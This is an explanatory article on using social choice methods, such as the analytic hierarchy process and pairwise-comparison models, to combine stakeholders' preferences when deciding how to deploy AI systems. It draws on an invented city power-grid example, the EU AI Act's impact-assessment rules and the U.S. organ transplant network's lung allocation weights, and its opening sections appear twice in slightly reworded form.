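# Social choice methods for aggregating stakeholder preferences in AI deployment decisions

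## The decision, the parties and the terms

Social choice theory is the study of how a group, usually an electorate or a committee, can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. The modern field dates from the early 1950s, when the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for merging people's rankings of three or more alternatives violates at least one of a few reasonable-looking requirements.

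An organisation that wants to deploy an AI system can use the same tools. It asks the people the system will affect what they care about, records their answers in a standard form, and applies a rule fixed in advance to turn those answers into a choice. Asking people is slow and costly, so researchers have also begun using language models to answer in their place. A model used this way is a stand-in (also called a proxy, persona or digital twin).

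The calculations use an example in which the city and the numbers are invented. The city wants an AI system to allocate electric power and has to pick one of three configurations, A, B or C. The network's operators, the residents of underserved districts and the regulator all have views on which one to pick.

### What a deployment decision can be

The simplest deployment decision is a yes or a no. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) examine each stage of building a machine-learning system and identify where outsiders have preferences that could count. Two of these points bear directly on deployment. The first, at the start, is authorisation of the use case, which means deciding whether anyone should build and use an AI system for this purpose at all. People may reject some uses however well the system works, and sometimes the best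 answer to a problem involves no technology. The second, near the end, is the decision whether to deploy the system, made when developers have a finished version and test results.

A problem with voting at the start is that nobody yet knows how the system will behave. Bachmann and colleagues therefore focus mostly on conditional authorisation, in which each party states the minimum requirements a system must meet to get its approval. In their example, some people would accept a filter for job applications only with proof that its bias is low enough. The group then has to agree on what to measure and on binding thresholds, such as the median of the figures people propose, so the developers know what they must achieve.

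Even with thresholds, there is still a decision to make later. A filter might meet a threshold on last year's applications and narrowly miss it on this year's, or the original wording might be ambiguous. Bachmann and colleagues expect such cases and suggest that the parties may then have to decide together whether the system has met the requirements.

A deployment decision can also be a choice among configurations. Developers trade off accuracy, safety, fairness and cost when they choose what to train a system for, and choices about data sources and guiding principles remain open while the system runs. An organisation that buys a system often faces these trade-offs as a short list of settings, as the city does. This kind of decision can overlap with the others, since thresholds may rule out some configurations before anyone compares the rest.

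If the parties compare only A, B and C, they can find out which is best, but not whether all three are worse than leaving the network as it is. The city can omit "do not deploy" only because we assume it has already authorised the use. Bachmann and colleagues argue that people readily repurpose AI systems and that preferences can differ sharply between uses, so each use needs its own approval. If the city later wanted the same system to choose which households to disconnect for unpaid bills, it would have to go through the approval process again.

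### Who counts as a stakeholder

A stakeholder is a person or group that the AI system affects or that has a recognised say in its use. It is widely accepted that affected people are stakeholders. Fuligni, Dominguez Figaredo and colleagues (2025), in *Would You Want an AI Tutor?*, include everyone whom a technology affects directly or indirectly, so a classroom tutor's stakeholders include parents and school staff as well as pupils and teachers. Bachmann and colleagues also include all affected actors, often the public at large, and not just those with an economic interest. The definition used here also includes bodies such as regulators, which have a say in the system's use but may not be affected by it.

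Bachmann and colleagues exclude the organisation that controls the system from the stakeholders in their formal model, reasoning that it ultimately decides what the system does and so has means of influence that nobody else has. In the example, that organisation is the city, and the operators are one of the parties whose preferences it collects.

Definitions this broad include more people than anyone could consult. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list several ways to reduce the number: drawing a representative sample, much as citizens' assemblies do; letting people elect representatives; or letting them delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children cannot easily state preferences about an AI system, so someone else has to speak for them. Bachmann and colleagues add that advocacy groups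 or regulators with the right expertise might represent the broader public. All these methods except sampling substitute one party's judgement for another's, even before a language model is involved.

Deployers often consult no stakeholders. Fuligni and colleagues describe how AI tools entered American schools through pilots, partnerships and purchasing decisions. Newark's school district was among the first to try Khanmigo, a tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and New York City piloted a teaching assistant with Microsoft. Students' and families' concerns came up informally, if at all, and often after a tool was in use. In 2024 New York's schools withdrew a $1.9 million proposal for an AI reading tutor after the city's comptroller intervened over privacy and governance. By then more than 46,000 students in 162 schools had reportedly used the tutor.

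Researchers have left out much the same people. Fuligni and colleagues examined 38 empirical studies of how people see language-model tools in education. Students took part in 82% of them and teachers in 32%, while parents and administrators appeared in none. The reviewers chose the studies to look for gaps, not as a systematic review, so the percentages are rough, but the absence of parents is still striking.

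One reason for the neglect is that the questions look technical. When organisations check an AI system for fairness, experts usually choose which characteristics to protect, which measure to apply and how much inequality to tolerate. Under a common convention, a system passes if one group receives favourable outcomes at no less than 80% of the rate of another. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) gave these choices to 26 people without AI expertise, in individual sessions about a credit-rating model. The participants considered characteristics well beyond the legally protected ones, used different measures for different characteristics, and set thresholds that varied from person to person but were stricter than the usual ones. A study of 26 volunteers and a hypothetical lender is too limited to show how strict the public would be, but it is good evidence that laypeople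 can set a threshold.

The other reason is cost, and here I think the deployers have a point.

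## The decision, the parties and the terms

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. Its usual subjects are elections and committees. The modern field dates from the early 1950s, when the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining people's rankings of three or more alternatives fails at least one of a few requirements that seem reasonable.

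An organisation that wants to deploy an AI system can use the same tools. It asks the people the system will affect what they care about, records their answers in a standard form, and applies a rule, chosen beforehand, that turns the answers into a decision. Asking people is slow and costly, so researchers have also begun using language models to answer in their place. A model used this way is called a stand-in here (papers also use "proxy", "persona" or "digital twin").

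The arithmetic will use an invented example with invented numbers. A city wants an AI system to allocate electric power and has to pick one of three configurations, A, B or C. The network's operators, the residents of underserved districts and the regulator all have views on which it should choose.

### What a deployment decision can be

The simplest deployment decision is whether to deploy a system or not. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) go through the stages of building a machine-learning system and identify where outsiders' preferences could count. Two of these points bear directly on deployment. The first is authorisation of the use case, at the start, which settles whether anyone should build and use an AI system for this purpose at all. People may reject some uses however well the system works, and sometimes the best answer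 to a problem involves no technology. The second is the decision to deploy, near the end, when developers have a finished system and test results.

The weakness of a vote at the start is that nobody yet knows how the system will behave. Bachmann and colleagues therefore focus on conditional authorisation, in which each party states the minimum requirements a system must meet to win its approval. Their example is a filter for job applications, which some people would accept only with proof that its bias is low enough. The group then has to agree on what to measure and on binding thresholds, perhaps the median of the figures people propose, so that the developers know what they must reach.

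Bachmann and colleagues suggest that even with thresholds, the parties may later have to decide together whether the system has met the requirements. For example, a filter might meet a threshold on last year's applications and narrowly miss it on this year's, or the original wording might be ambiguous.

A deployment decision can also be a choice among configurations. Developers trade accuracy, safety, fairness and cost against one another when they choose what to train a system for, and choices about data sources and guiding principles remain open while the system runs. An organisation that buys a system may face these trade-offs as a short list of settings, as the city does. This kind of decision can overlap with the others, because thresholds may be used to rule out some configurations before the rest are compared.

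If the parties compare only A, B and C, they can find the best of the three, but not whether all three are worse than leaving the network as it is. The city can omit "do not deploy" from the list only because it is assumed to have already authorised the use. Bachmann and colleagues want a separate approval for each use, because AI systems are often repurposed and people's preferences can differ sharply between uses. Under that rule, the city would need a new approval if it later wanted the same system to choose which households to disconnect for unpaid bills.

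### Who counts as a stakeholder

A stakeholder is a person or group that the AI system affects or that has a recognised say in its use. The first criterion is widely shared. In *Would You Want an AI Tutor?*, Fuligni, Dominguez Figaredo and colleagues (2025) include everyone whom a technology affects directly or indirectly, so the stakeholders of a classroom AI tutor include parents and school staff as well as pupils and teachers. Bachmann and colleagues also include all affected actors, often the general public, not just those with an economic interest. The second criterion adds bodies such as regulators, which may not be affected themselves.

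Bachmann and colleagues exclude the organisation that controls the system from the stakeholders in their formal model, because it ultimately decides what the system does and so has means of influence that nobody else has. In the example, that organisation is the city, and the operators are one of the parties whose preferences the city collects.

Definitions this wide include more people than anyone can consult. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list several ways to reduce the number: drawing a representative sample, much as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, letting people elect representatives, or letting them delegate their say to others. Small children cannot easily state preferences about an AI system, so someone else may have to speak for them. Bachmann and colleagues add that advocacy groups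 or regulators with enough expertise might represent the broader public. All of these methods except sampling substitute one party's judgement for another's, even when no language model is involved.

Deployers often don't consult stakeholders. Fuligni and colleagues describe how AI tools entered American schools through pilots, partnerships and purchasing decisions. Newark's school district was among the first to try Khanmigo, a tutor that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and New York City piloted a teaching assistant with Microsoft. Students' and families' concerns came up informally, if at all, and often after a tool was already in use. In 2024 New York City's schools withdrew a $1.9 million proposal for an AI reading tutor after the city's comptroller intervened over privacy and governance. More than 46,000 students in 162 schools had reportedly used the tutor.

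Researchers have left out much the same people. Fuligni and colleagues examined 38 empirical studies of how people see language-model tools in education. Students took part in 82% of them and teachers in 32%, while parents and administrators appeared in none. The percentages are rough because the review was a targeted search for gaps rather than a systematic review.

One reason for the neglect is that the questions look technical. When organisations check an AI system for fairness, experts usually choose which characteristics to protect, which measure to apply and how much inequality to tolerate. A common convention is to pass a system if one group's rate of favourable outcomes is at least 80% of another's. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) gave these choices to 26 people without AI expertise, in individual sessions about a credit-rating model. The participants considered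 characteristics well beyond the legally protected ones and chose different measures for different characteristics. Their thresholds varied but were stricter than those experts usually set. This is good evidence that laypeople can set a threshold, but a study with 26 participants and a hypothetical lender cannot establish how strict the public would be.

The time needed to consult people is a better excuse. In a related experiment, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, helped 18 people turn their own ideas of fairness into measurable criteria. Each session took about 95 minutes, with a researcher present who sometimes had to program a participant's criterion on the spot. The sessions took more than 28 hours in total and covered only one question.

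### What current rules require

The EU AI Act's *Article 27* requires some deployers (organisations that use an AI system under their own authority) to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which categories of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harms they risk. It must also describe the human oversight and what it will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

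Article 27 requires a deployer to name the affected groups but not to consult them. A recital to the Act suggests that deployers could involve representatives of those groups, but recitals create no duties. Data protection law goes slightly further by requiring an organisation that assesses a risky use of personal data to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate".

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, a deployer whose data protection assessment already covers a point may refer to that assessment or copy the relevant part into the rights assessment. The digital-rights network EDRi notes in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the rights assessment survived pressure to weaken or remove it, but worries that the shortcut could narrow it to data protection risks.

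The amendment also postponed the duty. Article 27 and the other rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply. The delay is partly due to late technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated to October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

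The city in the example would probably not have to carry out an assessment even after 2027. Article 27 exempts systems under the critical-infrastructure heading of Annex III, which covers safety components in the supply of electricity. If a failure of the allocation system would endanger health and safety, the system is a safety component and the exemption applies. If the system serves only efficiency or convenience, it is not a safety component under the amended Act, so that heading does not make it high-risk. An assessment could be required only if the system fell under another heading of Annex III.

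In the United States, the main reference is the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023 and is now revising. It recommends that organisations collect and use feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed a system. A concept note by Sheh and Stanley (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, announces a version for critical infrastructure, the city's sector. Neither the framework nor Article 27 contains a method for reaching a decision when the people consulted disagree.

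### Options, objectives and the city's numbers

An option is a possible choice, such as a system configuration or not deploying at all. Social choice theorists usually call it an "alternative". The city has only three options, but listing them can be difficult in other cases. For the behaviour of a chatbot, Conitzer and colleagues consider single responses, all possible responses and probability distributions over responses.

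An objective is a measurable way in which options differ. The city uses cost saving, coverage of underserved areas and resilience, and scores each from 0 to 1, where higher is better. An option's outcome profile is its scores on all the objectives, and each row below shows one profile.

| Option | Cost saving | Coverage of underserved areas | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
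| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Configuration A saves the most money, B is the most resilient and C reaches the most underserved areas. Because no configuration is best on every objective, engineers cannot settle the choice on technical grounds alone. It depends on how much each objective matters, and to whom.

Objective weights are numbers that sum to one and represent how much one stakeholder cares about each objective, given its scale. Suppose a coverage of 1 means that every underserved district gets reliable power. If the city redefined 1 to mean that half of them do, the same step on the scale would represent half as much improvement, and the residents' weight on coverage would have to fall to express the same priorities.

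How to obtain weights from people, for instance by asking them to compare objectives in pairs, is a subject of its own. In the example they are simply given. A stakeholder's score for an option is then a weighted sum: multiply each of the option's scores by the stakeholder's weight for that objective and add the products. For the operators and configuration A,

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.54 + 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.71.

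The same calculation for every group and configuration gives the following, with weights in the order cost saving, coverage, resilience.

| Stakeholder | Objective weights | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.39 | A, B, C |
| Residents of underserved districts | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | C, B, A |
| Regulator | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.57 | B, C, A |

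All three groups accept the same outcome profiles, but each ranks a different option first. Better measurement of the system would not resolve this disagreement.

The last column holds less information than the scores beside it, because a ranking gives only the order of the options, while scores also show how far apart they are. The operators' best and worst options differ by 0.32 and the regulator's by only 0.08, which the rankings don't show. But scores require more trust than rankings. The operators give A 0.71 and the residents give C 0.70, but the operators would not necessarily be about as pleased with A as the residents would be with C. Every group's weights sum to one by construction, whether the group stands to lose a little money or to spend evenings without light.

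A preference profile lists the preferences of all stakeholders, with one entry for each. The city's profile has three entries, which may be rankings, scores or another kind of answer. An aggregation rule is a fixed procedure that turns a preference profile into a joint choice or ranking. Even a procedure that always picks the operators' favorite option fits this definition, so theorists judge rules by social choice conditions, such as the requirement to follow unanimous preferences.

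Voting rules that all look fair can pick different winners from the same ballots. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three alternatives and three well-known rules each pick a different winner. The choice of rule can therefore decide the outcome, which is a good reason to choose the rule before anyone has seen the answers.

The city's data still lack two things. The first is a set of group weights, which set how much each stakeholder group counts in the joint decision. Bachmann and colleagues think these weights may need to change from one stage of a system's development to the next, and that a democratic process should set them. The second is any record of disagreement within a group. The residents of the underserved districts have a single row in the table, as if they all agreed on how much money a more reliable supply is worth.

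## Comparing objectives in pairs with the analytic hierarchy process

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, calculates weights for objectives from people's judgments of which of two objectives matters more to them, and roughly by how much. Most people can make these judgments, but few could say offhand that coverage deserves a weight of 0.6 and cost saving 0.2.

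AHP also appears in work on AI deployment. Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, proposes a readiness score for language models in investment banking, calculated as a weighted sum of seven ratings such as factual accuracy and traceability. Ahuja lists AHP as one way a bank could set the weights, but the paper's headline results weight all seven equally.

### From answers to a matrix

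AHP begins with a hierarchy that has the goal at the top, the objectives below it and the options at the bottom. The city's goal is to choose a configuration, its objectives are cost saving, coverage and resilience, and its options are A, B and C. Respondents compare every pair of objectives, so n objectives require n(n − 1)/2 questions, which is three for the city and 21 for Ahuja's seven ratings. Respondents can also compare the options in pairs on each objective, but then adding an option may reverse the order of two others. The city already has measured scores for its options, so it needs only the comparisons of objectives.

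Respondents answer on a scale from 1 to 9, where 1 means equal importance, 3 moderately more, 5 strongly more, 7 very strongly more and 9 extremely more. The even numbers are for judgments in between. AHP treats these answers as ratios, which requires the strong assumption that people who say "moderately more important" mean "3 times as important".

Suppose the residents judge coverage to be 3 times as important as either cost saving or resilience, and those two to be equally important. Each entry below is the importance of the row's objective divided by that of the column's.

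| | Cost saving | Coverage | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost saving | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Coverage | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Resilience | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

The residents supply only three of these numbers. The diagonal entries are always 1, and each remaining entry is the reciprocal of the one opposite it across the diagonal. For example, if coverage is 3 times as important as cost saving, cost saving is a third as important as coverage. Mathematicians call this a reciprocal matrix.

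Stakeholders cannot express every set of priorities with whole numbers from 1 to 9. The regulator gives resilience a weight of 0.4 and the other two objectives 0.3 each, so resilience is 1.33 times as important to it as either of the others. The regulator would have to answer 1, which produces three equal weights, or 2, which gives resilience 0.5 and the others 0.25 each.

### From the matrix to weights

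The simpler way to get weights is to take the geometric mean of each row by multiplying its three entries and taking the cube root. The coverage row gives the cube root of 9, about 2.08, and each of the other rows gives the cube root of 1/3, about 0.69. Dividing each mean by the sum of all three gives 0.2 for cost saving, 0.6 for coverage and 0.2 for resilience, which are the residents' weights in the running example.

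Saaty's own method uses the principal eigenvector. Multiplying an entry by the weight of its column gives an estimate of the weight of its row. In the coverage row these estimates are 3 × 0.2, 1 × 0.6 and 3 × 0.2, which all equal 0.6, so they agree perfectly and add up to 3 times the weight. When answers conflict, the estimates in a row differ. The eigenvector method then looks for weights such that every row's estimates add up to the same multiple of that row's weight. In symbols, with A for the matrix and w for the list of weights,

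A w = λ w,

where λ is the largest number for which a solution exists, called the largest eigenvalue. It equals the number of objectives if the answers fit together perfectly, and is larger otherwise.

The residents might instead judge coverage 2 times as important as resilience, resilience 3 times as important as cost saving, and coverage 3 times as important as cost saving. These answers conflict slightly, because the first two imply that coverage is 6 times as important as cost saving.

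| | Cost saving | Coverage | Resilience | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost saving | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Coverage | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.82 | 0.53 |
| Resilience | 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.14 | 0.33 |

The largest eigenvalue is about 3.054. The eigenvector and the geometric mean always give the same weights for three objectives, but they can differ for four or more if the answers conflict.

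With the new weights, the residents' scores for A, B and C would be 0.40, 0.62 and 0.70, almost the same as before, and C would still come first. This check is useful because weights are less precise than they look. Chen, Boggess and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, note that different ways of asking about preferences can produce different weights for the same person. They represent each weight as a range instead of a single number. If one option wins throughout the range, the exact weights don't affect which option comes first.

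### Checking whether the answers fit together

The consistency ratio measures how badly a respondent's answers conflict. It is the consistency index, (λ − n)/(n − 1), divided by the average index of matrices filled in at random, which Saaty put at 0.58 for three objectives. For the second matrix, the index is (3.0536 − 3)/2, or about 0.027, so the ratio is about 0.046. The residents' answers pass because this is below Saaty's usual limit of 0.10. If they had called coverage and cost saving equally important and kept their other two answers, the ratio would have been about 0.32, and the city should have asked them to reconsider their answers.

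Passing the check is weak evidence of careful thought, because someone who answers 1 to every question gets a perfect ratio of zero. A coherent person can also fail. Someone who finds coverage 5 times as important as resilience, and resilience 5 times as important as cost saving, should rate coverage 25 times as important as cost saving, but the scale stops at 9. Entering 9 gives a ratio just over the 0.10 limit.

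A strict limit can also exclude many respondents. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, asked pairs of law students to apply AHP to legal questions, to provide a benchmark for language models doing the same. An expert had trained the students in depth, yet the researchers discarded 12 of the 20 sets of annotations because the criteria were invalid or the comparisons inconsistent. Discarding that many responses in a consultation could leave mainly the views of people who are comfortable with ratios.

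Another approach is to correct the answers automatically. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) accepts consistency ratios up to 0.15 and adjusts the entries that conflict most with the others. Its comparisons come from a language model. With a human stakeholder, automatic adjustment would record an answer the person never gave, so it is better to show people the conflict and let them resolve it.

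### Combining several people's answers

A group can merge its members' judgments into one matrix and calculate weights from that, or calculate each member's weights and then merge those.

An ordinary average doesn't work for merging judgments, because the result can depend on which way the question is asked. Suppose the three parties in the example give judgments that match their weights exactly. Coverage is then 1/6 as important as cost saving to the operators, 3 times as important to the residents and equally important to the regulator. The average is about 1.4, so coverage seems to matter more. But if the city asks how important cost saving is relative to coverage, the answers are 6, 1/3 and 1. Their average is about 2.4, so cost saving seems to matter more.

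The geometric mean avoids this. It gives 0.79 for coverage against cost saving and 1.26 for cost saving against coverage, which are reciprocals. János Aczél and Saaty proved in 1983 that it is the only rule with this property that also meets a few other natural requirements, such as adopting any judgment that everyone shares. Ahuja recommends the geometric mean for merging experts' matrices.

The two routes can lead to different weights. If the three parties count equally, merging their judgments gives 0.37 for cost saving, 0.30 for coverage and 0.33 for resilience. Averaging their finished weights gives 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, which reverses the order of coverage and resilience. The geometric mean used to merge judgments is more sensitive to very low values, so the operators' weight of 0.1 for coverage lowers the merged result more.

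Merging judgments makes sense for a panel of experts trying to answer the same question. Because the city's parties have different interests, it is better to calculate each party's weights separately first, so that everyone can see what each party wanted before anything is combined.

### Importance depends on the range

The main objection to AHP is that the question "How much more important is cost saving than resilience?" has no definite meaning until the respondent knows how much of each is at stake. Saving half the budget matters more than making a network slightly more resilient, but saving a few euros does not.

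The objection is correct, and the operators' scores show that a mismatch can change the ranking. On the city's original scales, they prefer A to B by 0.71 to 0.57. Suppose an analyst takes the common step of rescaling each objective so that the worst of the three configurations scores 0 and the best scores 1, but keeps the operators' weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. A now scores 1 on cost saving and 0 on everything else, for a total of 0.60. B scores 0.43, 0.57 and 1, for a total of 0.61. The operators' first choice has changed from A to B, although their priorities and the configurations are the same.

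This happens because the configurations differ by 0.7 on cost saving and coverage but by only 0.2 on resilience. Rescaling stretches the 0.2 difference to the full length of the scale, so the old weight of 0.3 makes resilience count for far too much.

Swing weighting is the standard remedy. The operators imagine a configuration with the worst score on every objective and say which single objective they would most like to move from worst to best. They would choose cost saving (0.2 to 0.9) and give that swing 100 points. Rating the other swings against it, they would give about 17 points to coverage (0.2 to 0.9) and about 14 to resilience (0.5 to 0.7) to match their original priorities. Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.76, 0.13 and 0.11. With these weights, A wins comfortably on the rescaled scores. Resilience, which had three times the weight of coverage on the original scales, now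 has slightly less weight than coverage.

AHP can include the same information. The city could ask how many times as valuable the swing in cost saving is as the swing in resilience. The matrix, eigenvector and consistency check would work the same way, but the city would have to know the ranges before asking anyone.

### How American transplant officials used AHP to allocate lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for distributing donated organs in the United States, used AHP when it redesigned its lung policy. The old rules divided patients into classes with hard boundaries, such as a circle around the donor's hospital. Under the new policy, called continuous distribution, each patient gets a score out of 100, and the patient with the highest score has priority. The weights determine how many of the 100 points each attribute can contribute.

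*Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports the results of a public AHP exercise that ended in early October 2020. The 196 respondents compared six attributes: medical urgency, survival after the transplant, biological difficulty in finding a match, being under 18, having been a living donor, and the efficiency of placing the organ. Comparing every pair took 15 questions, and one more question compared two kinds of efficiency. The average respondent took eight minutes, or about half a minute per question.

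Professionals from transplant hospitals made up 44% of the respondents and patients 31%. According to OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2020) for 15 October, the patient category had 57 members, most of them transplant recipients or their relatives. Only 17%, about ten people, were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. Staff said that informed participation mattered more than a large sample. That is reasonable if the exercise is meant to start a discussion, but less so if its numbers are used in the score.

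Alcorn calculated the overall result in two ways. The first weighted every respondent equally, which favoured the hospital professionals. The second, used in the table, weighted six occupational and public groups equally, so about eight laboratory professionals had as much influence as about 86 hospital professionals. The figures for the old policy are estimates from past allocation records.

| Attribute | Old policy (%) | Public AHP exercise (%) | Weight adopted (%) | Weight since May 2026 (%) |
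|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7 | 18 | 25 | 23.61 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19 | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biological difficulty of matching | 5 | 18 | 15 | 14.17 |
| Under 18 | 4 | 22 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Prior living donor | none | 11 | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency | 81 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

A rating scale converts each attribute to a number from 0 to 1, and the score is a weighted sum of these numbers. Under the first weights adopted, candidates received all 20 points for age if they joined the list before turning 18 and none otherwise.

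The committee treated the AHP results as one input among several. In a briefing for the network's board, OPTN (2021) reports that predicted combined survival was best in simulations that gave urgency and survival after transplant 25% each. Raising the share of the score for being a child above 20% made little further difference to children's transplant rates in the simulations. The committee also modelled 15% and 20% for placement efficiency but kept the respondents' 10%. According to OPTN, respondents wanted urgency and survival after transplant to make up about a quarter of the score each, but Alcorn's figures for the equally weighted groups are only 18% and 19%.

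For prior living donors, the committee chose a weight of 5%, although respondents favoured about 12%. One of its reasons was that a higher weight would take points from other attributes. This reason is weak because, if all the other weights shrink in proportion, every candidate who was never a donor loses the same percentage of their score, and the order among them stays the same. The committee also noted that prior donors very rarely need a lung.

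The exercise's results depended on the range of values compared. The estimate that distance made up 81% of the old policy came from comparing a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Alcorn notes that the figure was far lower with less extreme distances, though distance still outweighed every other factor.

OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2020) for 21 October reports the exchange rates that staff calculated from the weights. Under the old policy, one day less of expected survival on the waiting list counted as much as being 1.2 nautical miles closer to the donor. Under the public's AHP weights it counted as much as 27.2 miles, and under the committee's own AHP weights, 47. One member found the distances unsettling and said they would have answered differently if the comparisons had included numbers. Staff had considered a survey with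 detailed scenarios, but chose AHP because they thought such surveys worked less well with patients. Even so, some patients found AHP stressful and felt they were "playing God".

Survival after transplant caused similar trouble. The exercise defined it as survival for one year, and the committee gave it only about a third of the weight it gave urgency. Members said they would have answered differently about longer survival. The chair pointed out that almost all recipients live for a year, so one-year survival varies little between candidates, which justifies a small weight. The public weighted survival and urgency about equally, but some respondents may have been thinking of longer survival. The score that OPTN eventually adopted measures expected survival over five years, rather than the one year used in the exercise.

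Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, make the more basic criticism that AHP was used to ask people how to rank patients, when people care about the results of the whole system, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list. They would have people compare those results directly.

The network later used AHP for kidneys, with 431 participants (OPTN, 2022). The lung weights have since changed without a new AHP exercise. After continuous distribution began in 2023, organisations increasingly offered lungs to patients out of the official order. In November 2025, the board responded with an emergency decision to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and cut the other weights in proportion (OPTN, *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, 2025). The change took effect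 in May 2026.

The board also replaced the rating scale for distance, which matters more than the increase in weight. Under the old formulas, a candidate 1,000 nautical miles from the donor scored about 1.25 points less than one 400 nautical miles away. Under the new formula, the gap is 9 points, about seven times as large, although the weight on distance rose only by half.

Patients and relatives who commented on the proposal in June 2026 wanted the old weights back. Several endorsed a letter in which the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, objected that the board had acted before any public comment and against the unanimous advice of its lung committee. The emergency change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts or replaces it.

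## Comparing whole outcomes in pairs and fitting weights

Showing people two complete outcome profiles and asking which they prefer also makes clear how much of each objective is at stake. The city would put A's scores next to B's, and a resident would decide whether B's better coverage and resilience are worth the smaller saving. An analyst then works out which weights could explain the choices, so the resident never has to name a ratio or a weight.

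### How one answer narrows the weights

Suppose a person scores options by a weighted sum. If they prefer B to A, B's score must be higher, so

w · (B − A) > 0,

where w is the person's list of weights and the dot stands for taking the weighted sum. B scores 0.4 less than A on cost saving, 0.4 more on coverage and 0.2 more on resilience. With w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the weights on those three objectives, the answer means that

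−0.4 w₁ + 0.4 w₂ + 0.2 w₃ > 0.

Because the weights sum to one, this simplifies to w₁ < (1 + w₂)/3.

The possible sets of three weights form a triangle, with all the weight on one objective at each corner. The answer cuts the triangle along a straight line and rules out the third of it nearest the cost-saving corner. The residents' weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) are in the part that remains. The operators would choose A, and that choice would rule out the other two thirds.

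The residents also prefer C to B, which leaves three eighths of the original triangle. Everywhere in that region, C comes first, B second and A third. Two answers therefore settle the ranking, although the residents' weight on coverage could still be anything from 0.25 to 1.

With only three options, the city could simply ask for a ranking. Weights become useful if the options change, for example if the supplier offers a fourth configuration or new tests revise the scores.

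The method makes a strong assumption. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) points out that under a weighted sum, the answer depends only on the difference between the two options, so raising coverage by 0.1 in both A and B could never change anyone's choice. The assumption would not hold for a resident who cares about coverage mainly until every hospital has power.

### Allowing for mistakes

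If the analyst treats every answer as certain, one careless answer removes the person's true weights for good. Probability models avoid this by making the better option the likelier choice instead of the guaranteed one. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a score s and sets the probability that the person picks option i over option j at

P = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

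The analyst applies it to one person by replacing s with that person's weighted sum times a constant k, which is larger for people who answer more consistently. The residents score B 0.20 higher than A, and the regulator scores it 0.08 higher. If k is 10, the residents choose B 88% of the time and the regulator 69%.

The probit model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, assumes that a person's impression of each option varies from moment to moment around an average μ, with a spread σ. In the form given in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025),

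P = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With 0.17 in the denominator, the residents choose B 88% of the time and the regulator 68%. The two models are usually this close, so the choice between them matters little.

An analyst can then use maximum likelihood to find the weights that make the person's answers most probable. Alternatively, the analyst can start with a probability distribution over possible weights and update it with Bayes' rule after each answer. Both methods can also pool many people's answers, but the resulting weights describe the group rather than any individual.

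In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) fitted a model of this kind to each of 837 American crowdworkers. Each participant chose between two hypothetical job-matching models 20 times. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much the person valued each of seven measures of performance and fairness, such as accuracy and the ratio of favourable predictions for Black and White applicants.

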